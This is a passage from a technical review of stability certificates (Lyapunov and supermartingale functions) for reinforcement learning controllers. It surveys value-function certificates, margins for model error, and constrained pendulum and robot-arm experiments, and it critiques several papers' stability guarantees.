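A learning agent computes a candidate for L anyway, namely its estimate of future reward. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, show when this candidate works. In the simplest case, the system stays in T once it arrives, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step there and 0 elsewhere. Let V(s) be the expected discounted reward from s under a fixed policy, with a discount factor γ below 1. The most anyone can earn is 1/(1 − γ), and the certificate is the shortfall,

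W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − V(s),

which is also the expected discounted number of steps outside T.

Outside T there is no immediate reward, so V(s) = γE[V(s′)], and V rises by (1 − γ)E[V(s′)] on average. If the expected time to T is at most H steps from every state, E[V(s′)] is at least γᴴ⁻¹, so W meets the drift condition. For a system that always takes seven steps to reach T, with γ = 0.99, W starts at 6.79 and drops by 0.94 on the first step.

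The theorem assumes that the policy reaches T with probability 1, which is what the certificate is supposed to prove, so in practice the theorem is used together with a check. The designer trains a policy, computes W and tests the drift condition at every state. Passing this test proves that the policy reaches T with probability 1. The theorem guarantees that a policy that reaches T in bounded expected time will pass if its value function is exact.

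Abate and colleagues ran the check on a 20 × 20 grid where a robot moves as intended with probability 2/3 and slips to either side with probability 1/6 each. They used eight tasks, such as reaching a zone without ever entering a hole, or returning to a zone infinitely often, which require a more general form of the certificate. For each task they tested one policy that succeeds with probability 1 and one that doesn't. The check accepted all eight successful policies and rejected the other eight, matching the results of an independent program that computes the probabilities. One rejected policy succeeds 83% of the time, but the method gives no guarantee for policies that succeed with probability below 1.

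In these experiments, Abate and colleagues knew all the probabilities and computed V by solving linear equations, without any learning. Their theorems also cover continuous states, where V would come from a neural network, but they leave tests of that case to future work. Small errors in V can matter a great deal. If each value is off by up to e, the average change in W is off by up to 2e, so e must be below γᴴ⁻¹/2. For γ = 0.99 and H = 1,000, that limit is about 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 100. With γ = 0.999, it is about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1,000, which is much easier to achieve.

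The certificate covers one policy, but a designer can use it to build a descent constraint, which allows only actions that lower W by at least a fixed δ on average. If δ is no larger than the certified policy's smallest average descent, every state has at least one allowed action. The guarantee then extends to any agent that chooses among the allowed actions.

### A margin for model error

Suppose now that the model's predicted next state may be off by a distance of up to e, and that L changes by at most K per unit of distance. If the predicted descent is at least Δ + Ke, then

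L(actual next state) ≤ L(predicted next state) + Ke ≤ L(s) − Δ,

so the real descent is at least Δ and Theorem 1 applies. The designer only has to raise the threshold that each action must pass.

However, some states may no longer have an action that passes. Let the state be a number x with L = |x|, so K = 1, and suppose that the best action in each state halves x. Take e = 0.03 and Δ = 0.05. The best action has a predicted descent of |x|/2, so the constraint can be satisfied only if

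|x|/2 ≥ 0.05 + 0.03, or |x| ≥ 0.16.

The designer has to widen the target from the single point 0 to the interval |x| ≤ 0.16. Any agent that starts at |x| = 1 and obeys the constraint then reaches the target within 17 steps. A smaller Δ shrinks the target but raises the limit on the number of steps. With Δ = 0.01, the target is |x| ≤ 0.08 and the limit is 92 steps. No positive Δ shrinks the target below |x| ≤ 0.06, because at |x| = 0.06 an error of 0.03 can cancel the entire reduction from halving.

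Using a single K for all states can make the margin much larger than necessary. With L = x² on the interval from −10 to 10, L changes by up to 20 per unit of distance, so the margin is 20 · 0.03 = 0.6. With Δ = 0.05, the predicted descent 0.75x² is large enough only where |x| is at least 0.93. But after a halving step from x = 1, the state is near 0.5, where L changes by only about 1 per unit. Using the slope around the predicted next state instead of the largest slope on the interval lowers the limit on |x| to 0.28.

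### Learning the model while staying in a certified region

The error bound e can also vary between states and actions. A model built from data is usually accurate where there are many measurements and poor elsewhere. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted next state for each state and action, together with a standard deviation σ. The standard deviation is small near past measurements and large far from them. Under assumptions about how smooth the true system is, e can be replaced by βσ, where the factor β depends on δ, because with probability at least 1 − δ the prediction error is at most βσ for all states and actions at once.

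Their method starts with a known L, a rough model and a controller that works near the target. It then repeats these steps:

1. Find a policy and the largest sublevel set of L in which the policy's predicted descent exceeds the error margin at every point of a grid, with an allowance for the states between grid points. This set is the certified region.
2. Inside that region, try the state and action about which the model is least certain, provided that every next state within the error bounds is still in the region.
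3. Update the model with the result.

An exploratory action is allowed to raise L, because the policy can bring the system back from anywhere in the certified region. Each measurement reduces the uncertainty, which can make the next certified region larger. In the example with L = |x| and Δ = 0.05, suppose the error bound is 0.03 + 0.2x², which grows with the distance from the data. Halving then passes the test for |x| between 0.17 and 2.3. If new data reduce the bound to 0.03 + 0.1x², the upper limit rises to 4.8.

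Berkenkamp and colleagues trained a neural-network policy in this way to keep a simulated pendulum upright, and the pendulum never fell over during learning. Their proofs are for systems without random disturbances. The confidence bound also depends on a smoothness assumption that the data cannot confirm, since a system can behave unexpectedly where nobody has measured it. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* that the method's need for a grid limits it to rather simple systems with few state variables.

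### Four strengths of claim

Papers on learned controllers often use the word "guarantee" for quite different things. The table orders the claims from strongest to weakest.

| Claim about L | What the designer needs | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verified over a whole region | A correct model, or a bound on its error throughout the region | The system leaves the region |
| Valid for a family of models | A family that contains the true system | The system is outside the family, or changes during a run |
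| Valid with a stated confidence | Enough data, and an assumption that links them to what they don't show | The sample was unlucky, or the assumption is false |
| Observed at test points | Test results | Anything at the states not tested |

The solver used by Chang and colleagues and the check by Abate and colleagues both support claims of the first kind. Berkenkamp and colleagues verify a whole region, but their error bound holds only with a stated confidence.

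Tests at sampled states can look more convincing than they are. If L falls at every one of 10,000 randomly chosen states, one can be 95% confident that it fails to fall at no more than 0.03% of states. That may be enough for an agent that wanders at random, but the descent constraint is meant to cover every agent, including one that learns to prefer the states where L fails to fall, for instance because a fault in L lets it avoid some cost there.

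### One certificate for many models

Mallik and Žikelić treat unknown constants, such as a drift or the strength of the noise, as extra state variables that never change. A certificate L(s, u) can then depend on their values u, and one proof covers every value in a given range. The method requires polynomial equations of motion and enough knowledge of the noise to compute its averages.

In the angelic version, the action that makes L descend may depend on the constants u, so the agent has to know them while it runs, even though the designer did not know them beforehand. In the demonic version, the agent does not need to know them, because every action makes L descend for every u.

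Both versions need u to stay constant, as the matrices A₁ and A₂ from the discussion of common Lyapunov functions show. If u permanently selects A₁ or A₂, L(s, u) can be L₁ or L₂ respectively, but if u alternates between them, the state grows without limit. If u may change during a run, the designer needs an L that does not depend on u, or a margin like Ke that covers the worst value at every step.

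Mallik and Žikelić also use the method to map which values of the constants are acceptable. Their program tries to prove that some strategy reaches the target with probability at least 0.9 for a whole box of values. If that fails, it tries to prove that every strategy misses the target with probability at least 0.1. If neither attempt succeeds, it cuts the box in half and tries each half. On three variants of one random walk, it classified 85% of the range within two and a half minutes with the better of two solvers. For one variant, it could not reach 87.5% in 15 minutes.

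The second kind of result needs rechecking, because the faulty demonic example described earlier came from the same program.

### Certificates from samples alone

Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, study the case where the designer has no model and can only run the system, with a fixed policy and finitely many states. They first show that no number of samples fixed in advance, based only on the number of states and actions and the desired confidence, is always enough to learn a certificate or to check one. Suppose that from some state the system moves on towards T with probability ε and otherwise stays put. Until the designer sees it move, that state looks exactly like a trap from which T can't be reached. To see it move at least once with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 samples if ε = 0.001 and 3 million if ε is one in a million. The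 designer doesn't know ε, which can be arbitrarily small.

The positive result assumes a known minimum p_min for all nonzero probabilities. The designer estimates the transition probabilities and uses the expected number of steps to T in the estimated model as L. In that model, L falls by exactly 1 per step on average. Let η be the sum of all the errors in the probabilities, and B the highest value of L. These errors change the expected next value of L by at most Bη, so in the true system L falls by at least 1 − Bη per step on average. The certificate is therefore valid for the true system if Bη, which corresponds to Ke, is below 1.

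Akshay and colleagues tested this condition on seven small systems. They altered known probabilities by a chosen amount instead of drawing samples, which let them compare the proved descent with the actual one. The table shows five of the seven systems.

| System | Highest value B | Error η | Proved descent, 1 − Bη | Actual smallest descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 5.0 | 0.010 | 0.950 | 0.998 |
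| Chain | 15.7 | 0.010 | 0.843 | 0.997 |
| Cycle with one bottleneck | 82.5 | 0.020 | −0.650 | 0.783 |
| Cycle with rare forward steps | 200 | 0.0167 | −2.333 | 0.500 |
| 100 states, one rare transition | 10,667 | 0.010 | −105.7 | 0.958 |

The certificate was valid for all seven systems, but the condition proved it for only four. Rare transitions make B large, and a single state with a high L loosens the bound for all the others. The bound can be tightened slightly using only the fact that probabilities sum to 1. Errors that add probability to some transitions must remove the same amount from others, so they can raise the expected next value of L by at most Bη/2. This proves a descent of 0.175 for the cycle with one bottleneck, which the original condition could not certify.

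The sample size that the theory prescribes in advance is far too large to collect, even for small problems. If p_min is 0.1 and the target is five steps away, η has to be below about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Estimating a single probability of one half that precisely takes more than 200 trillion samples. In practice, a designer could instead collect data, compute B in the estimated model, and check whether a confidence bound on η is below 1/B. If it is, the certificate holds with the stated confidence, and the argument does not depend on p_min. The negative result still applies, because nobody can tell beforehand how long the designer will have to keep collecting data.

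### A stability test that no data can pass

Han and colleagues want to avoid checking L state by state. They replace all the separate conditions with one average over M test runs of T steps each. Let c(s) be the squared distance from the target, capped at a maximum c̄, and let L lie between α₁c and α₂c for two positive constants. The test is that, averaged over all steps of all runs,

L(s′) − L(s) + α₃c(s) is at most −ε, for some positive α₃ and ε.

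The theorem assumes that the system settles into a single long-run distribution at a certain minimum speed, and that the starting states cover a neighbourhood of the target. If the runs are also long enough, it gives a probability, which increases with M and T, that the expected squared distance goes to zero.

The two requirements contradict each other. Within a run, all the changes in L cancel except for the first and last values, so the average equals

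(L(last state) − L(first state))/T + α₃ · (average of c).

L is always between 0 and α₂c̄, so this cannot be lower than −α₂c̄/T, and ε can be at most α₂c̄/T. But the condition on the length of the runs implies that ε is at least (α₂ + α₃)c̄/T, which is larger. No set of runs can meet both conditions, so the theorem never applies. Han and colleagues use runs of 250 steps in their experiment, but with the settings they list, the length condition would require at least 150,000.

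A better inequality would not help much. Once a system has settled into its long-run distribution, L neither rises nor falls on average, whether or not the system is stable. That leaves only the average of c to measure, and it has to be exactly zero. A finite sample can't distinguish zero from a very small positive number unless the designer has further information, such as the p_min of Akshay and colleagues.

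The learning algorithm that Han and colleagues derive from the test may still be useful. In a simulation where a cart has to balance a pole and return to the middle of its track, the algorithm brought both cart and pole to rest from several starting positions. REINFORCE, the standard algorithm it is based on, failed to settle the cart and left the pole swinging. These results were observed only at the points tested.

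### A linear model of a quadrotor

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *LC-SAC*, build L from data for drones with up to 12 state variables, far more than a grid could handle. They describe the state by a longer list z of features, between 7 and 22 numbers, chosen so that a linear equation

z′ = Az + Bu

predicts the next list reasonably well. The idea goes back to Koopman's theory, in which a nonlinear system becomes exactly linear if the list may be infinitely long. For the finite list, they fit the matrices A and B to recorded flights and solve the Riccati equation, which gives L = zᵀPz for some matrix P. The learner is SAC, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. During training it pays a penalty when the linear model predicts that L will rise, based on the worst quarter of the cases in each batch.

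Kushwaha and Biron acknowledge that the guarantee covers only the linear model. It also holds only if the policy satisfies the descent condition at every state, which a penalty does not ensure. Kushwaha and Biron also run the method with a required descent of zero and claim that the model still converges to its target, but a model that stays still away from the target also satisfies that condition, so the condition does not guarantee convergence.

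Kushwaha and Biron also adjust the model in a way that takes it further from the real system. For the cart and pole, the fitted matrix A makes some deviations grow by 31% per step when the controller does nothing. They divide the whole matrix by 1.31 before computing L and use the altered model for the predictions during training. In a one-dimensional version, z′ = 1.31z + u becomes z′ = z + u. Doing nothing then appears to leave L unchanged and incurs no penalty, although the deviation grows by 31% in the model fitted to the data and the controller has to counteract that growth. A margin of Ke could restore a guarantee for the real system, but only with a bound on the prediction error at every state. Kushwaha and Biron report average errors over test data, which were small for positions and larger for the drone's rates of rotation.

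Kushwaha and Biron compared LC-SAC with plain SAC on six simulated tasks, using five random seeds for each. LC-SAC earned 8% to 15% less reward on the four drone tasks. It earned 3% to 4% more on the two tasks with a cart and pole, but this difference was much smaller than the variation between seeds. LC-SAC's reward varied less between seeds than plain SAC's in five of the six tasks. Another version of the method, which added a reward bonus for lowering L, earned 46% to 94% less reward than plain SAC on the drone tasks. They conclude that stable flight needs a "hard constraint", but their own method also works through a penalty.

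## Experiments with and without the constraint

The theorems limit how badly a constrained agent can do, but experiments are needed to find out how badly an unconstrained learner behaves in practice and how much the constraint reduces performance once learning is over. Perkins and Barto ran ten such simulated experiments for their 2002 paper, on the pendulum and the three-joint robot arm, each with and without random disturbances.

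All ten used the learning algorithm Sarsa(λ) with λ = 0.8. Sarsa estimates the future cost of an action as the cost of the current step plus the estimated cost of the action the agent takes next, and λ controls how far each correction spreads back to earlier steps. Every experiment had 25 independent runs. In learning trials, the agent took a random action on a tenth of its steps. In test trials, it neither learned nor explored, so these trials show what the policy would do in use.

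### Four learners and one pendulum

In the swing-up task without disturbances, four learners had different control laws to choose from:

- The *constrained* learner had only the two energy-raising laws, so L = 2 − E fell at every step.
- The *mixed* learner had those two laws and could also apply full torque in either fixed direction for a second.
- The *constant-torque* learner had only full torque in either direction.
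- The *free* learner had the two constant torques and a linear-quadratic regulator that catches the pendulum near upright.

For the first three, the agent's task ended when the energy reached 2, and the pendulum then swung to upright with the motor off. The free learner controlled the motor all the way to upright. Perkins and Barto gave this learner the regulator because an agent that switches between two constant torques once a second can rarely reach the small goal region.

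Each run had 20,000 learning trials, with a test trial after each. Each trial started from rest and stopped after 900 seconds if the pendulum had not reached the upright position. The table gives times in seconds.

| | Constrained | Mixed | Constant-torque | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 learning trials, mean | 25.4 | 35.8 | 62.1 | 317 |
| First 10 test trials, mean | 25.4 | 70.7 | 222 | 584 |
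| Last 1,000 learning trials, mean | 21.2 | 21.0 | 21.4 | 22.3 |
| Last 1,000 test trials, mean | 21.0 | 19.8 | 19.5 | 18.7 |
| Longest learning trial | 34.6 | 80.9 | 171 | timeout |
| Longest test trial | 35.2 | timeout | timeout | timeout |

The constrained learner performed well from the start. Its first ten test trials took about as long as the 24.8 seconds that the stronger energy-raising law takes on its own. Half of the free learner's first ten test trials timed out, and the successful ones took about 270 seconds on average, if we count a timeout as 900 seconds.

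In 500,000 test trials, the constrained learner never needed more than 35.2 seconds, about a tenth of 340 seconds, the lowest deadline Theorem 1 could give here. The mixed learner had the same energy-raising laws available, yet some of its test trials timed out. Perkins and Barto conclude that good performance at all times requires the agent to descend, and that merely offering it descending actions is not enough. They capped the pendulum's speed at 6 because some unconstrained learners developed policies that drove it towards infinity, so the simulations don't show some of the worst behaviour.

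By the end of training, all four learners beat the fixed controller, but the order had reversed, with the constrained learner taking 12% longer than the free learner. In the first ten learning trials alone, the free learner took about 2,900 seconds longer than the constrained learner. After training it was 2.3 seconds faster per trial, so it would need nearly 1,300 trials to make up that time.

### Why the constrained pendulum is slower

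The motor can add little energy while the pendulum is turning round, and the energy-raising laws delay the turn because they always push in the direction of motion. Perkins and Barto explain that braking just before the turn works better. This briefly lowers the energy, but the pendulum turns sooner and spends more time moving fast.

Suppose the pendulum is 0.5 radians from hanging and swinging outwards at a speed of 0.1. We can compare two ways of using full torque over the next second.

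| | Push in the direction of motion | Push towards the bottom throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the pendulum turns | 0.38 s | 0.14 s |
| Energy change up to the turn | +0.004 | −0.002 |
| Energy change over the whole second | +0.035 | +0.054 |

Braking lowers the pendulum's energy by 0.002 at first, but after one second the pendulum has gained 50% more energy than it would have under the energy-raising law. The constrained learner can get part of this benefit by switching to its weaker law near the turn, which makes the pendulum stop sooner.

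Theorem 1 allows braking, because the push towards the bottom lowers L by 0.054 over the whole second. The loss in this example comes from the two control laws, which keep L from rising even during an action. An agent with the masked constant torques described earlier could brake here and still have a guarantee. It might lose less performance, but none of the ten experiments tested one.

The free learner also had the advantage of not having to switch the motor off at E = 2, so it could keep accelerating the pendulum towards upright and slow it down on arrival.

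### Exploration changes the ranking

The unconstrained learners had an advantage only in test trials. In the last 1,000 learning trials, when all agents still explored, the constrained learner took 21.2 seconds, the mixed learner was 0.2 seconds faster, and the other two were slower. A random action by the constrained learner still adds energy, whereas a random constant torque may remove it. For an agent that must keep learning while in use, the constraint therefore caused almost no loss of performance on this problem.

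Exploration also prevented timeouts, the worst failures. The mixed and constant-torque learners timed out in test trials but never while learning. An occasional random action is enough to free an agent that keeps repeating the same small swing.

### A pendulum that never stays upright

With random disturbances, the task was to minimize the number of seconds in a 999-second trial that the pendulum spent more than about 30 degrees from upright. One agent had three designed laws, which all steer the energy towards 2 when the pendulum is beyond that angle and differ only in the torque they apply within it. The other had to learn the whole task with constant torques of −0.225, 0 and +0.225. Each of the 25 runs had 1,000 learning trials and 1,000 test trials.

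| | Designed laws | Constant torques |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 test trials, mean cost | 287 | 925 |
| Last 100 learning trials, mean cost | 279 | 301 |
| Last 100 test trials, mean cost | 193 | 203 |
| Worst test trial | 635 | 999 |

The best single law has a cost of about 570, far higher than either agent's final cost. Perkins and Barto describe the difference between the agents' final costs, 193 and 203, as on the edge of statistical significance. The designed laws did not visibly harm final performance here, perhaps because they restrict the agent only while the pendulum is away from upright. Once it is upright, both agents choose among the same three torques.

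Both agents have the same guarantee under Theorem 2, so the early difference between them measures the value of knowing how to swing up a pendulum. The agent with constant torques was still learning to do this after 300 trials.

### The robot arm

The arm experiments come closest to isolating the effect of the constraint. The unconstrained learner chose among five controllers, four of which could raise L. The constrained learner had the same five, but with those four modified to switch to A₁ whenever L did not fall fast enough. Both learners had the same goal, cost and starting positions. The cost of a trial grows with the arm's distance from its target and with the torque the motors use beyond what is needed to hold the arm at the target.

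Each run consisted of 1,000 rounds, and in every round the agent made one learning trial and one test trial from each of nine starting positions. Trials stopped after 250 seconds.

| | Constrained | Unconstrained | Constrained, with disturbances | Unconstrained, with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 rounds, learning, mean cost | 478 | 806 | 491 | 862 |
| First 10 rounds, test, mean cost | 445 | 2,219 | 458 | 1,168 |
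| Last 100 rounds, learning, mean cost | 353 | 442 | 360 | 474 |
| Last 100 rounds, test, mean cost | 320 | 284 | 327 | 308 |
| Worst single test trial, cost | 2,412 | 244,510 | 2,488 | 244,580 |
| Longest test trial | 10.9 s | timeout | 12.4 s | timeout |

The unconstrained learner's worst test trial had about a hundred times the cost of the constrained learner's worst. A few such trials dominate the early test averages and make them very uncertain. The average of 2,219, for example, has a margin of error of 1,900. The early learning trials are better evidence, with average costs of 806 ± 19 without the constraint and 478 ± 7 with it.

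After training, the constraint raised the cost by 13% without disturbances and by 6% with them. Both learners still did much better than A₁ alone, which had a cost of 434 without disturbances and 448 with them. While the agents were exploring, the constrained learner performed better by at least 20% through the end of training. Without disturbances, the constrained learner's longest trial was a learning trial of 11.7 seconds, far below the limit of about 215 seconds that we calculated for any agent that switches among the repaired controllers. The agents learned to reduce cost, and the fastest way to reduce it is usually to bring the arm to its target.

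### The designs of 2000

Perkins and colleagues had seen the same trade-off two years earlier, with Q-learning on a pendulum. They ran each of the three StaRL designs 20 times, with 100,000 learning trials per run. In the main comparison, the learner had a 99% share of control in StaRL2 and StaRL3. StaRL1 and StaRL2, in which the learner may not raise L, began almost equally well, while StaRL3, in which the learner may do anything, began much worse.

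In the final test trials, StaRL3 was the best of the three and about 6% faster than the fixed controller. Its test times improved as the learner's share of control grew. In late learning trials, however, it was only about as fast as the fixed controller, whatever the learner's share. Here too, the extra freedom helped only when the agent stopped exploring.

### What these comparisons isolate

Most of the comparisons changed more than the constraint. The constrained and free pendulum learners differed in their action sets, their goal sets and the agent's control of the final swing, so the 12% loss cannot be attributed to the descent constraint alone. The mixed learner is a better match for the constrained one, because it had the same goal set and only added two actions. The constrained learner lost 6% relative to it. But the mixed learner also had twice as many actions, which may account for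 some of its slower start. The three StaRL learners had two, three and five actions.

The arm experiments avoid these problems, but they measure the effect of only one repair. A repair that allowed a slower descent would leave the agent more freedom near the target and might reduce performance less.

The experiments also do not test safety on the way to the target. In the pendulum task, the three learners with the energy goal all kept E at or below 2, whether or not their actions met the descent constraint. The results come from a single research group, which used one learning algorithm per paper and systems whose equations the designers knew exactly.

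### A learned function as a shield

More recent work replaces the hand-made L with a neural network. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, simulated a two-joint arm that has to follow a moving reference while it carries an unknown load. Their baseline is the Slotine–Li controller of 1987, which adjusts its estimates of the arm's masses as the arm moves. A SAC agent adds a correction of up to 10 newton-metres to each torque. A shield then moves the total to the nearest torque for which the learned function V satisfies

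V′ ≤ −αV, with α > 0,

according to a model that is partly learned as well.

They tested one trained controller with eight loads and two levels of friction, five times each. The table gives the typical tracking error in radians for six of the loads.

| Load (kg) | Baseline, normal friction | Learner with shield, normal friction | Baseline, high friction | Learner with shield, high friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
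| 0 | 0.500 | 22.103 | 0.465 | 0.584 |
| 0.2 | 0.418 | 3.602 | 0.400 | 0.917 |
| 0.4 | 0.416 | 0.194 | 0.405 | 0.209 |
| 0.6 | 0.459 | 0.491 | 0.450 | 0.389 |
| 0.8 | 0.518 | 0.637 | 0.467 | 0.650 |
| 1.5 | 0.689 | 0.879 | 0.646 | 0.861 |

The learned controller halved the error at 0.4 kg, but it beat the baseline in only three of the 16 combinations of load and friction. Cirrincione and Fagiolini describe 0.4 kg as the centre of the training distribution. However, they sampled around five loads with a mean of 0.74 kg, close to where the controller did worse than the baseline. They also report a 32% improvement at 0.2 kg with high friction, but their table shows an error more than twice the baseline's.

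With no load and normal friction, the error of 22 radians is three and a half turns. Cirrincione and Fagiolini attribute this mainly to the shield. It requires an enormous torque when the torque has almost no effect on V, as the projection does for the pendulum near its turning points. Switching the shield off in such states reduced the instability but did not remove it, which suggests that the policy contributed too.

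### What the shield added

A separate test at 0.4 kg switched parts of the controller off. It used a different α, so its numbers differ slightly from those above.

| | Error, normal friction | Error, high friction |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline alone | 0.417 | 0.398 |
| With learner, no shield | 0.397 | 0.327 |
| With learner and shield | 0.247 | 0.304 |
| With learner, shield and a margin for model error | 0.443 | 0.452 |

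At this load, the shield improved average performance, the opposite of what Perkins and Barto found after training. Their worst-case result did not hold here either, since the shielded arm had by far the largest errors at light loads. But the two studies are hard to compare because the 2026 agent trained with the shield on, so turning it off afterwards does not show what an agent trained without it would have learned. Also, a function V that adapts to the policy during training can become part of the controller and improve its tracking, which a fixed L cannot do.

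The version that performed best has no margin for model error, so the stability proof covers it only if the model is exact. With a margin of 0.5, the arm tracked worse than under the baseline. If V can change by up to 600 per unit of distance, as Cirrincione and Fagiolini conservatively estimate, that margin covers model errors of only about 0.0008.

A deeper problem with the proof is that the descent condition must fail at some point in a long run, however good the model is. V is positive unless the tracking error and the joint angles are all zero. If V kept shrinking exponentially, the arm would have to come to rest at angle zero while also following a reference that never stops moving, which is impossible.

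Cirrincione and Fagiolini do not compare how often the condition failed with and without the shield. They report that, late in training, the average violation stayed around the limit allowed by the training objective. They also say that the arm never lost track of the reference in 80 runs with loads of at least 0.4 kg, but only 60 of those runs had loads that heavy.

### When the shield acts most of the time

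On a simulated two-joint arm without friction or load, the shield changed about 9% of the actions late in training. On a simulated Franka Panda, an industrial arm with seven joints, it acted on 36% of steps after 40 episodes of training from scratch. The tracking error was then 0.165 radians, against 0.162 for the baseline, a controller that uses the arm's exact equations and so left the learner little to improve.

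When Cirrincione and Fagiolini instead resumed training from an earlier checkpoint, the shield acted on about 70% of steps. They tried nine variants of the reward and training conditions, but none changed this. The errors were also higher, between 0.178 and 0.186. They argue that V had adapted to the old policy, so the shield pushed the agent back whenever it tried something new. They recommend training V from scratch whenever the reward or the task changes.

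In a companion paper, *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory*, Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) attribute the 70% instead to training in which the policy and the shield worked against each other. Results in the first paper suggest that this is not the full explanation, because the same reward led to 36% from a fresh start and 71% from the checkpoint.

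In the companion paper, the agent sets the gains of a controller instead of correcting its torques, and the training objective includes the descent condition. Cirrincione and Fagiolini prove that the shield never acts at the optimum of this problem, which is true almost by definition because the optimum has to satisfy the condition. For training that stops earlier, they claim that the share of steps on which the shield acts is at most a constant times the average distance between the agent's proposals and the allowed set. This is wrong in general. If every proposal lies outside the set, the shield acts on every step, whether the distance is 0.001 or a millionth. We should expect such cases because the best allowed choice often lies on the edge of the set.

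The experiments in the companion paper compare network designs, all trained under the descent condition, on a two-joint arm whose friction depends on its past motion in a way that the sensors cannot measure. At the two shorter memory lengths, the proposed design reduced the tracking error by 12 and 19 percentage points more than a standard Transformer network did. At the longest memory length, the advantage disappeared, and four of ten training runs either diverged or produced a policy that did not account for the load. In any run that diverged, V cannot have kept falling as the theorem requires. A likely reason is that the hidden friction also affects V′, so a shield that uses only the measured state cannot guarantee that an action makes V fall.
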